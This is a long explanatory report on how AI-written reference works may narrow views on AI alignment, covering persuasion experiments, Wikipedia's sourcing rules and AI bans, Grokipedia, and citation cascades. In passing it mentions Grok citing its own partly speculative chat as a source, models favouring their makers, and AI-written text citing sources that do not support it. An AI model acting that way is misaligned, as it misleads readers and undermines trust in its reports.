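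In the same example, the AI steers the group but does not homogenize it. Everyone receives the same average of edited posts, so the AI moves the whole group without changing the differences between its members. If there are two groups that never talk to each other, a weight of 0.2 moves each group's average 29% of the way to ν, so the gap between the groups shrinks by 29%. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics are somewhat closer to this second case because they seldom write papers together.

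These results come from mathematical models, although Tsirtsis and colleagues also found amplification when they simulated the process on data from real social networks. How strongly alignment researchers follow one another's posts is unknown. AI writing help also doesn't always have the same effect on whether groups separate or merge. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) found that AI-suggested messages can make people less likely to sort themselves into like-minded groups. People who stay in mixed groups keep hearing opposing arguments, whether or not they end up agreeing.

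### Prior knowledge and spotting AI text

People who already know a subject seem harder to persuade, though the evidence is uneven. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, summaries of benefits affected attitudes more among people who were less familiar with the topic and among people who trusted AI. Neither pattern was clear for the effect of harm summaries on attitudes. Participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the page may have affected their ratings.

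Knowing about AI may also help people resist a biased model's influence. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than the general public changed their opinions less on one set of topics. Most other comparisons showed no clear benefit, and the researchers treat the result as a hypothesis to test. About 54% of people who talked with a biased model correctly said it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that it influenced them less than it influenced those who didn't recognize the bias.

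Machine learning specialists can't reliably recognize AI-written text either. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with machine learning expertise, most of whom had doctorates or equivalent degrees. The participants read research abstracts in three versions: the original, one that a language model had edited, and one that the model had written from the full paper. Those who had to guess the model's role were confident in their guesses but not reliably correct.

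The study used Llama 3.1 8B, which was a small model even when it was new, so abstracts by current models are probably at least as hard to identify. Participants rated the edited abstracts highest and the fully generated ones lowest. They also tended to prefer abstracts they thought people had written. A researcher who tries to discount AI-written summaries of alignment papers will therefore sometimes discount a colleague's work and trust a model's. The study measured recognition and trust, but not whether the abstracts changed anyone's opinion.

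### Experiments on attitudes to AI risk

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report how 89 people's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI changed during an evening at Harvard. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

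| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people's estimates had no clear relation to their familiarity with the arguments. After everyone had heard the same discussion, those less familiar with the arguments tended to give higher estimates. An AI-written explainer could also move the opinions of newcomers and specialists further apart if newcomers accept its conclusion and specialists ignore it.

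The event had no control group, and some people may have raised their answers because they felt they were expected to. Only ten people called themselves experts, and two of them account for the whole fall in that group.

Field ran a randomized test as part of his survey of AI experts. Participants rated nine statements about AI safety, read one of four short passages, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, one by Bill Joy that dealt mostly with other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, an ordinary news article about AI, served as the baseline. Concern rose slightly after reading, but neither this rise nor the differences between passages were statistically significant.

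Field suggests that the experts' worldviews are robust, which would fit the weaker effects found elsewhere among knowledgeable people. But the test was too small to establish this. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage. If a passage moved opinions by a quarter of a standard deviation, as the search summaries did, a simple comparison of two groups that size would detect the effect only about 13% of the time. Asking the same people before and after the reading makes the test more sensitive, but probably not sensitive enough.

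The other experiments apply only partly to alignment. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subject, so they resemble newcomers or busy officials more than alignment researchers. Most of the texts were deliberately slanted, so the smaller effect that Shu and colleagues found for ordinary GPT-4o summaries is probably a better guide to the effect of a reference work that aims to be fair. An article that gives several sides might have an even smaller effect.

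It is also unclear how long the effects last. Jakesch, Fisher, Xu, Shu and their colleagues all measured opinions in the same session in which participants encountered the AI text, and a shift that disappears by the next morning would matter little. But people may consult similar AI-written texts repeatedly. If each reading moved everyone a tenth of the way to the same position and nothing faded, seven readings would cut the standard deviation of opinions by more than half (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

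A direct test would be fairly simple and could copy the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which people answered questions about AI, read a briefing packet, and answered again. One packet consisted of articles on severe, large-scale risks from AI. Researchers could instead give one group an AI-written article on alignment, another group several articles by people who disagree, and a third group nothing to read. They would need to compare the spread of opinions in each group as well as the average, and ask the same people again a few months later.

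## How do Wikipedia's sourcing rules shape what it says about alignment?

Wikipedia is probably what many people would read about alignment if AI-written references didn't exist, so its breadth is a reasonable standard for judging them. Its volunteer editors can't include every view they know of, because Wikipedia's rules favour journals, books and established news outlets, while much of the debate about alignment takes place on forums and in preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before a journal reviews them. People who work on AI safety also wrote or rewrote two of Wikipedia's main articles on the subject. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the positions on alignment Wikipedia covers.

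### Rules about views and sources

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to represent significant views "fairly, proportionately and without bias". Each view should get space according to its prominence in reliable published sources, and editors can leave out a view that almost nobody holds. Supporters who haven't published their view don't count. Suppose 30% of AI researchers think alignment is ordinary engineering, but only 5% of the reliable sources on alignment express that opinion, because its supporters see little reason to write about it. A strictly proportional section of 1,000 words would give the view about 50 words instead of 300. In practice, editors argue about these shares on each article's discussion page rather than calculating them, so the people who turn up have the most influence.

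A source usually counts as reliable on Wikipedia if its publisher has editors or reviewers who check the work. Forum posts, personal blogs and preprints mostly don't qualify unless the author is an expert whose earlier work on the subject has appeared with independent publishers. A Wikipedia editor may therefore be able to cite a well-known professor's blog post but not the same argument from an unknown forum user.

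If journals, books and newspapers discussed only twelve of the twenty positions in the earlier example, a Wikipedia article that followed the rules perfectly could cover at most 60% of them, while a language model also trained on the forums could in principle describe all twenty. The eight missing positions would probably be the newest and most technical. The rules may also affect the camps unequally, since a critic of extinction talk who writes conference papers and newspaper articles is easier to cite than a safety researcher who writes mainly on a forum.

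On the other hand, forums contain many unchecked arguments, and editors who aren't specialists have no good way to tell which are sound. Requiring a published source means they don't have to judge.

Wikipedia also bans original research, which includes combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. Suppose one paper reports that a model resisted being switched off, and another criticises artificial safety tests in general. An editor can't use the second to cast doubt on the first unless a published source has made that connection. This rule can keep good objections out of an article for years. But it would also exclude the uncited percentages that Claude supplied for the Longterm Wiki, because an editor's own extinction estimate is original research.

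Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest rule strongly discourages people from writing about themselves, their friends, their employers or anyone else they have close ties to. Wikipedia welcomes experts, and working in a field is not a conflict in itself, but experts who also want their field to grow are a harder case.

### The rewritten alignment article

In 2023, a group of people working on AI safety announced that they had rewritten Wikipedia's article "AI alignment" as an introduction to the problem. The contributors included the researchers Richard Ngo and Mantas Mazeika, two people from the Center for AI Safety, a copy editor and other Wikipedia volunteers. They also got extensive feedback on the forum where alignment researchers discuss their work. The group posted its plans on the article's discussion page and shared public drafts so that other editors could object.

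The article had about 20,000 unique readers in the month before the announcement, roughly as many as all of AISafety.info had in its early days. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had cited it. The group chose Wikipedia partly because readers find it more credible than a blog post. They trust it because of its rules and because they expect that nobody with a stake in the subject controls the text, so it matters who wrote the article.

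The group said most readers spend less than a minute on the page, so it asked other editors to favour changes that didn't make the article longer. This is sensible advice for an introduction, but it means a new position has to replace something already there.

By autumn 2026, after further changes by other editors, the article's opening section explained how AI systems can pursue the wrong goals, seek power and deceive people. It then reported that many prominent researchers and company leaders think misaligned AI could endanger civilization, and named several of them. The section mentioned disagreement only in the sentence "These risks remain debated," which came about 270 words into the article. At 240 words a minute, a typical reader would take more than a minute to reach it.

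Later, the article named 16 notable computer scientists who had pointed out risks from misaligned AI, and four sceptics. One sentence gave the sceptics' arguments that human-level AI is far off, that it would not seek power or would fail if it tried, and that it will not be hard to align. All of these positions count towards coverage, but the unequal space would lower the effective number of claims, D. The imbalance may be fair under Wikipedia's rules if published sources lean the same way. The two lists are not quite comparable, because someone can point out a risk without thinking it likely. The article also mentions elsewhere that people dispute whether future systems will pursue goals at all.

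The article's framing is harder to correct than the mix of people it names. The article presents addictive social media as a case of misaligned AI, in which companies told software to maximize clicks and got addiction as a side effect. Someone who studies corporate power might say that the software did what its owners wanted. Both accounts fit the facts, but the remedy looks like alignment research in the first and regulation in the second. An editor with a good source could add the second account, but the article would still be organized around the first.

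Wikipedia's sourcing rules favour books from major publishers. The article cites one such book, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, more than a dozen times, so one author's version of the argument gets a large role. An editor has labelled the claim that punishing an AI system for seeking power would teach it to hide the behaviour as "failed verification", which means that the cited source doesn't support it. Alignment researchers often make this argument, but Wikipedia readers can see that the citation is inadequate.

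### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. Wikipedia had no article on it until 2025, when two people interested in AI safety wrote one. The page didn't appear in Google searches until a volunteer reviewer approved it, and then it became a top result.

The two authors then published a forum post urging others to fill similar gaps. They argued that journalists, policy staff and students often start with Wikipedia, so writing articles is a low-effort way to build the field. They also thought a Wikipedia page makes a field look more credible to outsiders. One reader warned that enthusiasts who rushed to edit articles about their own community might break Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest rules, or appear to, and provoke a backlash that left the articles worse.

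By August 2025, the article's discussion page had a section on bad sourcing and conflict-of-interest editing, where an editor cited the forum post as evidence. A researcher who had written much of the article by then said that others were removing his material because it cited preprints, even though people in the field widely used and cited those papers. He thought the post might have turned editors against the article, and said he would now rather write his own piece elsewhere.

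Both sides had a reasonable case. Important results in machine learning often appear first as preprints, and an editor who waits for a journal will describe the field as it was a year or two earlier. An expert is also more likely to notice when a sentence is subtly wrong. But heavy citation within a small community is weak evidence that a result is correct. Navaie's pilot study suggests that alignment papers seldom cite the kind of independent check that Wikipedia's rules are meant to ensure. The forum post had also described the article as a way to promote the field, so other editors had reason to be suspicious even if every sentence was accurate.

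In May 2025, Wikipedia's *Mechanistic interpretability* described a field that tries to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand. The researcher's own draft from July, AryamanA's *Mechanistic interpretability*, gave a more ambitious aim, to "fully reverse-engineer neural networks". By autumn 2026, the Wikipedia article described an attempt to understand networks by analysing their structure, in a way similar to reverse engineering, and noted that one of the field's central hypotheses doesn't hold universally. The more modest wording is probably more accurate, though the versions alone don't show whether the dispute caused the change.

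The autumn 2026 version had 16 references: eleven to journals, conferences or workshops, three to magazines, one to a preprint and one to a publication by Anthropic. So the rules had not eliminated preprints or company research, but someone outside the authors' team had reviewed most of the sources. The article was short and didn't discuss whether the approach is likely to make AI safe, which is what a policymaker would most want to know.

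An article can also make a field look more settled than it is. In response to the forum post, someone suggested an article on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent should reason and act. A researcher in the area replied that too few people meant the same thing by the term, and that any article would just be its author's opinion. Wikipedia's requirement for independent sources should block such an article. A language model asked to write one would probably produce a confident summary, because nothing requires it to check whether researchers agree on what the field is.

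### Do researchers write differently because of Wikipedia?

Specialists rarely cite Wikipedia, but it can still influence them. The best evidence comes from a chemistry experiment described in Thompson and Hanley's *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, first posted in 2017. Doctoral students wrote 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. In January 2015, the researchers uploaded about half of the articles, chosen at random, and kept the rest as a control group. They then checked whether new journal papers came to resemble the uploaded articles more than the withheld ones.

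They measured resemblance by comparing word counts:

similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

Here v₁ and v₂ list how often each word appears in the two texts, with extra weight for rare words. Suppose, ignoring the weights, that one text contains "reward" twice and "goal" once, and the other contains "reward" once and "goal" twice. The top of the fraction is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and the bottom is √5 × √5 = 5, so the similarity is 0.8, or 80%. Most journal papers have little in common with any particular encyclopedia article, and the average similarity in the experiment was about 1.5%.

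Thompson and Hanley compared papers from the six months before the upload with papers from a six-month period that began three months after it.

| Chemistry articles | Change in average similarity to journal papers |
|---|---|
| Held back | −0.0255 percentage points |
| Uploaded to Wikipedia | +0.0075 percentage points |
| Difference | 0.0330 percentage points |

The difference was only about 2% of the average similarity, but it was concentrated in the papers closest to each topic. Among the most similar 4% of papers, the number of close matches rose by about 7%, or 41 papers from the publisher Elsevier. Elsevier had about 16% of the market, so the researchers estimated that each Wikipedia article influenced roughly 250 papers to some extent (41 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 256).

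About three-quarters of the difference comes from the fall in the control group. Research normally drifts from any fixed description as topics and vocabulary change, but the papers did not drift from the articles on Wikipedia. If alignment research works the same way, an encyclopedia article could slow the field's drift from the terms and problems the article describes. That would matter most for a young field whose first article came from one group.

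The effect was strongest in the introductions of papers and about half as large in the methods sections. This suggests Wikipedia influenced how chemists presented their work more than what they did in the laboratory, though methods may also take longer to change than the experiment allowed for. Similar wording also doesn't show agreement, since a paper that disputes an article's claims would use many of the same words. The study is evidence that Wikipedia influenced papers, but it didn't test whether they became more like one another.

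Papers cited in the uploaded articles later received 91% more citations than papers cited in the held-back ones. This result is less secure, because the difference was not statistically significant in one of Thompson and Hanley's three types of analysis. If it is right, removing a preprint from Wikipedia could reduce how often later researchers cite it.

The chemistry results may not apply to alignment. The researchers also tested 45 econometrics articles, but these had less than a thirtieth of the chemistry articles' views, and the test was too weak to detect an effect. Each chemistry article, or the page that absorbed it, averaged over 4,400 views a month, so the alignment article probably reaches more people. But alignment specialists follow the same forums and may have little need for an encyclopedia. The article is likely to have more influence on researchers from neighbouring fields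 who need a paragraph of background.

### AI-written text and the bans

Some of Wikipedia is now written with AI. In October 2024, researchers at Princeton University estimated that about 5% of 3,000 English articles created that August involved AI. Some of these articles promoted businesses or political interests. Others covered harmless topics, and their authors had probably used AI only to help with the writing. The estimate covers only new articles from one month, so it doesn't show how much of the whole encyclopedia was AI-written then or is now.

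Later checks focused more on quality. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, staff at Wiki Education, which trains new editors, describe spot-checking newcomers' citations to make sure the sources were real. In January 2026, the organization warned that the sources cited in AI-generated text often didn't support it. This is harder to catch than an invented reference because an editor has to read the source.

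In August 2025, editors of English Wikipedia made it easier to delete suspected AI-generated articles quickly. Under a guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others in March 2026. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the stricter rule that followed, worried that an AI agent working around the clock could do far more damage than a person.

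Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to "generate or rewrite article content", a rule editors accepted on 20 March. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content, and they may use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

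The first exception carries a warning that models can change the meaning of a text. Claude Haiku did this in a study by Abdulhai and colleagues when it corrected a student's grammar. An editor who checked carefully would catch such a change, but might miss it when tired.

Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports the vote as 40 to 2, while The Daily Perspective's *Wikipedia draws a line* (2026) reports 44 to 2. Adair says only that more than 40 editors took part. Support was overwhelming by either count, but few editors voted. Small groups set Wikipedia's rules as well as the framing of its articles, and fewer than 50 people decided this rule for an encyclopedia that had about 120,000 active editors in 2017.

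The German ban drew more voters and more opposition. It passed by 208 to 108 in a vote that ended on 15 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. Some opponents thought such a large change should need a two-thirds majority, or 211 votes. The policy covers discussion pages as well as articles, and repeat offenders can lose the right to edit. Editors may still use AI for research, spelling and grammar corrections, and fully checked translations.

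The rules are hard to enforce in both languages. Critics of the German ban pointed out that no detection method is reliable enough to settle a dispute. In *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, heise online notes that editors on the English site shouldn't reject a text for its style alone, because some people naturally write like a language model. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's editing software has warned people who paste in text that contains hidden traces of a chatbot. The warning will stop some careless copying, but people who retype the text won't see it.

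German Wikipedia also bars editors from citing outside texts that are recognizably AI-generated. In September 2026, English Wikipedia introduced a filter to look for citations that may have come from AI. These measures could help keep claims made in AI-written reference works on alignment out of Wikipedia, where a citation would give them more authority.

Fewer people may now see the results of this work. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported an 8% fall in human visits in 2025 and blamed generative AI and social media. Chatbots and search summaries often use Wikipedia's text without sending readers to the site. People who read the text there don't see the "failed verification" label or the argument on the discussion page, and they have no chance to become editors and add a missing view.

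The bans also don't cover who chooses the arguments. Like the official who builds a policy around a chatbot's list of risks, an editor could take the main positions on alignment from a chatbot and then write the section by hand from published sources. The German policy would allow this if the editor checked the material, and the English rule covers only generating and rewriting text. If many editors worked this way, Wikipedia's articles could become as narrow as the chatbot's answers, even if people wrote every sentence.

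## What happened when a model wrote a whole encyclopedia?

On 27 October 2025, the AI company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its language model, Grok, writes and edits. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers left-biased. Grokipedia opened with about 885,000 articles and had over six million by August 2026, though it apparently didn't change at all for five months of that year. Most of the first articles came from Wikipedia with few changes. Where Grok wrote more freely, the articles cited less reliable sources and leaned further right. Nobody seems to have compared the two encyclopedias' articles on alignment or existential risk. The published comparisons cover many subjects together or concentrate on politics.

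### Copying and rewriting

Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", according to Adair (2026) in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) measured how much of Wikipedia's text remained. The researchers collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the whole site, within days of its launch, and 56% of the articles carried a notice crediting Wikipedia as the source of their text. Triedman does contract work for Wikipedia's parent organization but did this study independently.

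They then used embeddings to compare the two versions of each article passage by passage. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for articles without it. Some articles without the notice also contained copied text. One, on an Indian power station, reproduced a Wikipedia sentence, including its grammatical mistake. The 56% figure therefore understates how much Grokipedia took from Wikipedia.

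Grok rewrote disputed subjects the most. Of 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93.1% had no notice. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that Grok was more likely to rewrite an article if it had many references, or if Wikipedia's editors had recently undone one another's changes. Readers would benefit most from a second account of these subjects. But when Hadad and colleagues mapped who does what to whom in articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, the maps for the two encyclopedias were largely the same. A similar rewrite of an article on alignment might describe the same researchers and the same disputes, but present some of the researchers more favorably.

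Grokipedia's articles are also long, but that doesn't mean they cover more. Adair, a journalism professor, found that the article about him had 5,600 words, compared with 700 in Wikipedia's, and included eight explanations of the rating scale of a website he founded. It contained 32 errors, though Grok seemed to have invented only seven of them. He still thought Grokipedia added details and context that Wikipedia often lacks.

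### Grok as author and editor

Readers can't edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. In Savage's *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), an experienced Wikipedia editor who had submitted over 100 suggestions explains that contributors have to cite sources and try to get Grok to accept the change. On Wikipedia she would have to persuade other people, who might not all have the same blind spots.

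Grok also suggests edits, which it then reviews itself. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Grok was making more than three-quarters of all suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own and 70% of those from people. In one case it suggested adding a congresswoman's refusal to give an interview, then rejected the addition as a minor personal conflict, so this kind of review can at least remove trivia.

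A small group of people also makes many of the suggestions. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that 13 users had made 42.6% of the human suggestions in their sample.

### A different mix of sources

Wikipedia prefers independent sources that have checked and interpreted the original material. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, asked Grok which sources Grokipedia prefers. According to Grok, official documents and verified users' posts on X, Musk's social network, rank level with or above peer-reviewed articles for several kinds of subject. News reports that show "emotional bias" rank lower, as do sources that dismiss a topic as pseudoscience without evidence. Grok may not describe its own methods correctly, but McGrady thinks the answer should at least show how Grok's developers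 want people to see Grokipedia.

A writer in Prospect found that his own website accounted for 23 of the 98 citations in Grokipedia's article about him, compared with 3 of 29 in Wikipedia's.

*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; updated October 2026) compared the citations in 1,000 pairs of articles on the subjects with the most Wikipedia edits. A language model sorted nearly 600,000 citations into eight types.

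| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| News and journalism, share of citations | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic work, share of citations | about 27% | about 10% |
| Academic work, in science and technology articles | 35% | 25% |
| Companies' own publications, in science and technology articles | 11% | 19% |

The share of user-generated material, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as large on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, and the share of publications by think tanks and other nonprofits was 2.7 times as large. Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected the articles in September 2026, when most of Grokipedia had probably not changed since April, so some of the difference could come from comparing older Grokipedia articles with current Wikipedia ones.

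Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites than among Wikipedia's. This seems to contradict the table, but they counted websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the work cited. A scholarly book that Wikipedia cites through Google Books counts as academic only by the second method. The studies also used different articles, almost a year apart.

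Grokipedia's looser rules could help an article on alignment, because Grok can use the preprints and forum posts that Wikipedia mostly excludes. But the article could also rely more on what AI companies publish about the safety of their own systems. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that Grokipedia's citations were spread more evenly over the eight types of source, but a company report, a blog post and a think-tank paper can all contain the same argument.

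The looser rules let in worse sources. In Triedman and Mantzarlis's data, sites that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable" made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. At least one site from Wikipedia's blacklist appeared in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. Wikipedia's own list is a questionable standard for a rival that objects to Wikipedia's choice of sources, but ratings by outside experts gave a similar result. Neither set covers most of the sites the encyclopedias cite.

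Grokipedia also contained 1,050 links to conversations between Grok and users of X. In one of them, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. Grok replied with a list that it described as partly speculative. Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt cited that conversation, so the source for the claim was the same model that wrote the article. Such links were a tiny share of all citations, but Grokipedia could in the same way cite an extinction estimate that Grok made up in a chat.

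### Political slant

*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles on heavily edited subjects. Grokipedia's articles were longer, had fewer references per word, and fell into two groups, one close to Wikipedia in meaning and style and the other sharply different. In the second group, the news outlets that Grokipedia cited most were further to the right than Wikipedia's, mainly in articles on history, religion, literature and art. An outlet's politics are only a rough guide to the content of an article that cites it, since a conservative newspaper can report an election result as accurately as a liberal one.

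Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, examined both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government. Four language models, including Grok, rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

| Model acting as judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
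|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.2% |

The four judges gave widely different ratings of how much bias there was, but all of them, even Grok, found more in Grokipedia. Vlahos and colleagues then compared the ratings with experts' scores for each politician's party. Grokipedia was more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favorable to those whose parties supported equality for gay and transgender people. Wikipedia leaned the other way on social issues, but less strongly.

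The judges' definition of neutrality resembled Wikipedia's policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. But when Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. Nobody checked the ratings against human judgements, which is a larger weakness. Most language models lean left of centre, so the judges may be more likely to detect a right-wing slant than a left-wing one.

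A slant on economics or gay rights is weak evidence of a slant on alignment, because people on the left and right can be equally worried or equally dismissive about it. It would matter more in articles about policy, such as whether governments should regulate AI companies. Some of these findings may also be out of date. The articles Vlahos and colleagues examined averaged about 15,500 words in Grokipedia's first version but 6,500 in its second, and most earlier studies had used the first.

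### Five months without updates

In the months after the launch, Grok typically ruled on a suggestion in about three minutes. It stopped ruling on them around 24 April 2026, and xAI made no announcement. DiResta and Robertson noticed when they saw suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks. They wondered at first whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a plain fact, that SpaceX had gone public on 12 June. Other users had already suggested it, some the day after it happened, and were still waiting.

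DiResta and Robertson then examined 34,519 articles with at least one suggested edit. They found no decisions on suggestions from the previous three months and 13,002 suggestions still waiting. To check whether Grok was making changes that didn't appear in the public record, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no differences in the text of any page.

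Some contributors complained on Reddit and X within weeks, but DiResta and Robertson didn't publish their analysis until 5 August, 103 days after the reviews stopped. Grokipedia had about 6.7 million visits that June, and chatbots that cite it could pass its outdated text on to people who never visited the site. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok began checking articles and processing suggestions again in late September. During the roughly five months without reviews, an article on alignment would have left out every new experiment, and readers would have had no obvious way to tell.

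The public record of edits had also become unreliable. After what appears to have been a mass rewrite on 14 March, many suggestions that Grok had accepted were listed as rejected. This happened to nine of the ten accepted edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales, although the changes seemed to be in the text. Anyone using the record to find out which criticisms of a safety technique Grok had rejected could have been misled.

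Wikipedia's articles also go out of date, and a small group of editors can neglect or dominate a subject, but no single decision stops all of its volunteers at once. xAI stopped updating every article at the same time, from those on ChatGPT and American politics to one on a second-division football club. The March rewrite carries the opposite risk, that one company can change every article at once.

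### Variety between encyclopedias and within them

Suppose Wikipedia's article on alignment covers 12 of the 20 positions in the earlier example. If Grokipedia copies the article, the two together still cover 12. If Grok writes from preprints and forum posts and covers 10 positions, 5 of which Wikipedia lacks, the two together cover 17. People who read both then see 85% of the positions instead of 60%. But people who switch from Wikipedia to Grokipedia see only 50%, so a second encyclopedia can widen the range of published views even though some of its readers see fewer of them than before.

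Having one author also makes a slant more likely to recur. Grok writes every Grokipedia article, whereas different volunteers write Wikipedia's articles on alignment, AI regulation and individual companies, so someone who reads several of those may meet different assumptions. Grokipedia's citation rate is also more uniform. In Mehdizadeh and colleagues' sample, citations per 1,000 words typically varied by about 25% of the average on Grokipedia and 47% on Wikipedia. Uniform citation rates don't prove uniform opinions, but Vlahos and colleagues found a slant in Grok's treatment of hundreds of politicians, which suggests that it carries over from one article to the next.

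Whether Grokipedia adds anything on alignment may depend on how Grok classed the subject. At launch, most articles on computing carried a notice crediting Wikipedia, while most on philosophy, politics and society did not. Grok could have either copied or rewritten an article on alignment. If Grok copied it, Grokipedia started with the framing that people working on AI safety gave Wikipedia's article in 2023, and a reader who compared the two would have mistaken a copy for a second opinion. Grok was probably more likely to rewrite an article on extinction risk, which is more openly controversial. xAI also competes with the other companies whose safety records Grokipedia describes, and models tend to favour their own makers.

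A rival encyclopedia may also affect Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies in which Leung and Strumpf found that pages with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more views and more human editing. Editing increased more where the two versions differed more. Grokipedia had favoured popular and disputed pages, which might have attracted more editing anyway, so the result depends on how well the study accounted for that. If the effect is real and extends beyond biographies, a Grokipedia article that disagreed with Wikipedia about alignment could lead volunteers to add a missing position to Wikipedia, or to spend more time arguing over the positions already there.

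## How can repeated citation make a few sources look like a consensus?

Twenty articles that make the same claim look like strong evidence for it, even if all of them took it from one source. In a citation cascade, a claim gains authority because later texts cite earlier ones that repeat it, without any new evidence. Economists have shown how something similar can happen even when everyone reasons well, and medical researchers have found citation cascades in published papers. Language models could make this worse, because they favour papers that are already famous and tend to pick the same papers as one another. Nobody seems to have mapped the citations behind a claim about alignment, so the evidence comes mainly from medicine, machine learning and the natural sciences.

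### How a cascade forms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) described situations in which a person does best to ignore their own information and copy the people who acted before them. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), sets out a simple version of the model, which works equally well with an example from AI safety.

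Suppose researchers decide one after another whether a safety technique works. Each runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, then announces a verdict. Later researchers see the earlier verdicts but not the test results. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own test.

The first researcher announces whatever their test showed. The second does too, because even a contrary result would only tie with the first. If both say the technique works, the third should agree even if it failed in their own test, since the results are two against one. The fourth knows the third would have agreed regardless, so they learn nothing from the third verdict and face the same choice. Everyone from then on repeats a conclusion that rests on two tests.

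If the first two verdicts conflict, they cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. A split only postpones the outcome, so the chance that the cascade is wrong is:

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%

If 21 researchers pooled their tests and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 3% of the time. But a cascade of a thousand researchers is about as reliable as a majority vote among five.

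Readers who don't notice the copying will be far too confident. Suppose a reader with no prior opinion sees twenty verdicts in a row that the technique works. If they realize only the first two carry information, they should put the odds that it works at about 5 to 1. If they count all twenty as separate tests, they get about 23 million to 1.

A cascade can also collapse quickly because so little evidence supports it. One public test with the opposite result would be enough to make the next researcher's own result matter again.

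The problem comes from passing on verdicts without the evidence behind them. When people in the model can see one another's test results, they almost certainly settle on the right answer eventually. Graded answers can also help, because "60% likely to work" reveals more than "works". A reference work that lists individual extinction estimates therefore gives later readers more information than one that reports that most researchers are worried. Someone who reads only summaries is close to the situation in the model, although real researchers don't give yes-or-no verdicts one after another, and many publish their data.

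### What agreement between sources is worth

Sources can share mistakes without copying one another, for instance because they all relied on the same report. A standard formula gives the number of independent sources that n related ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

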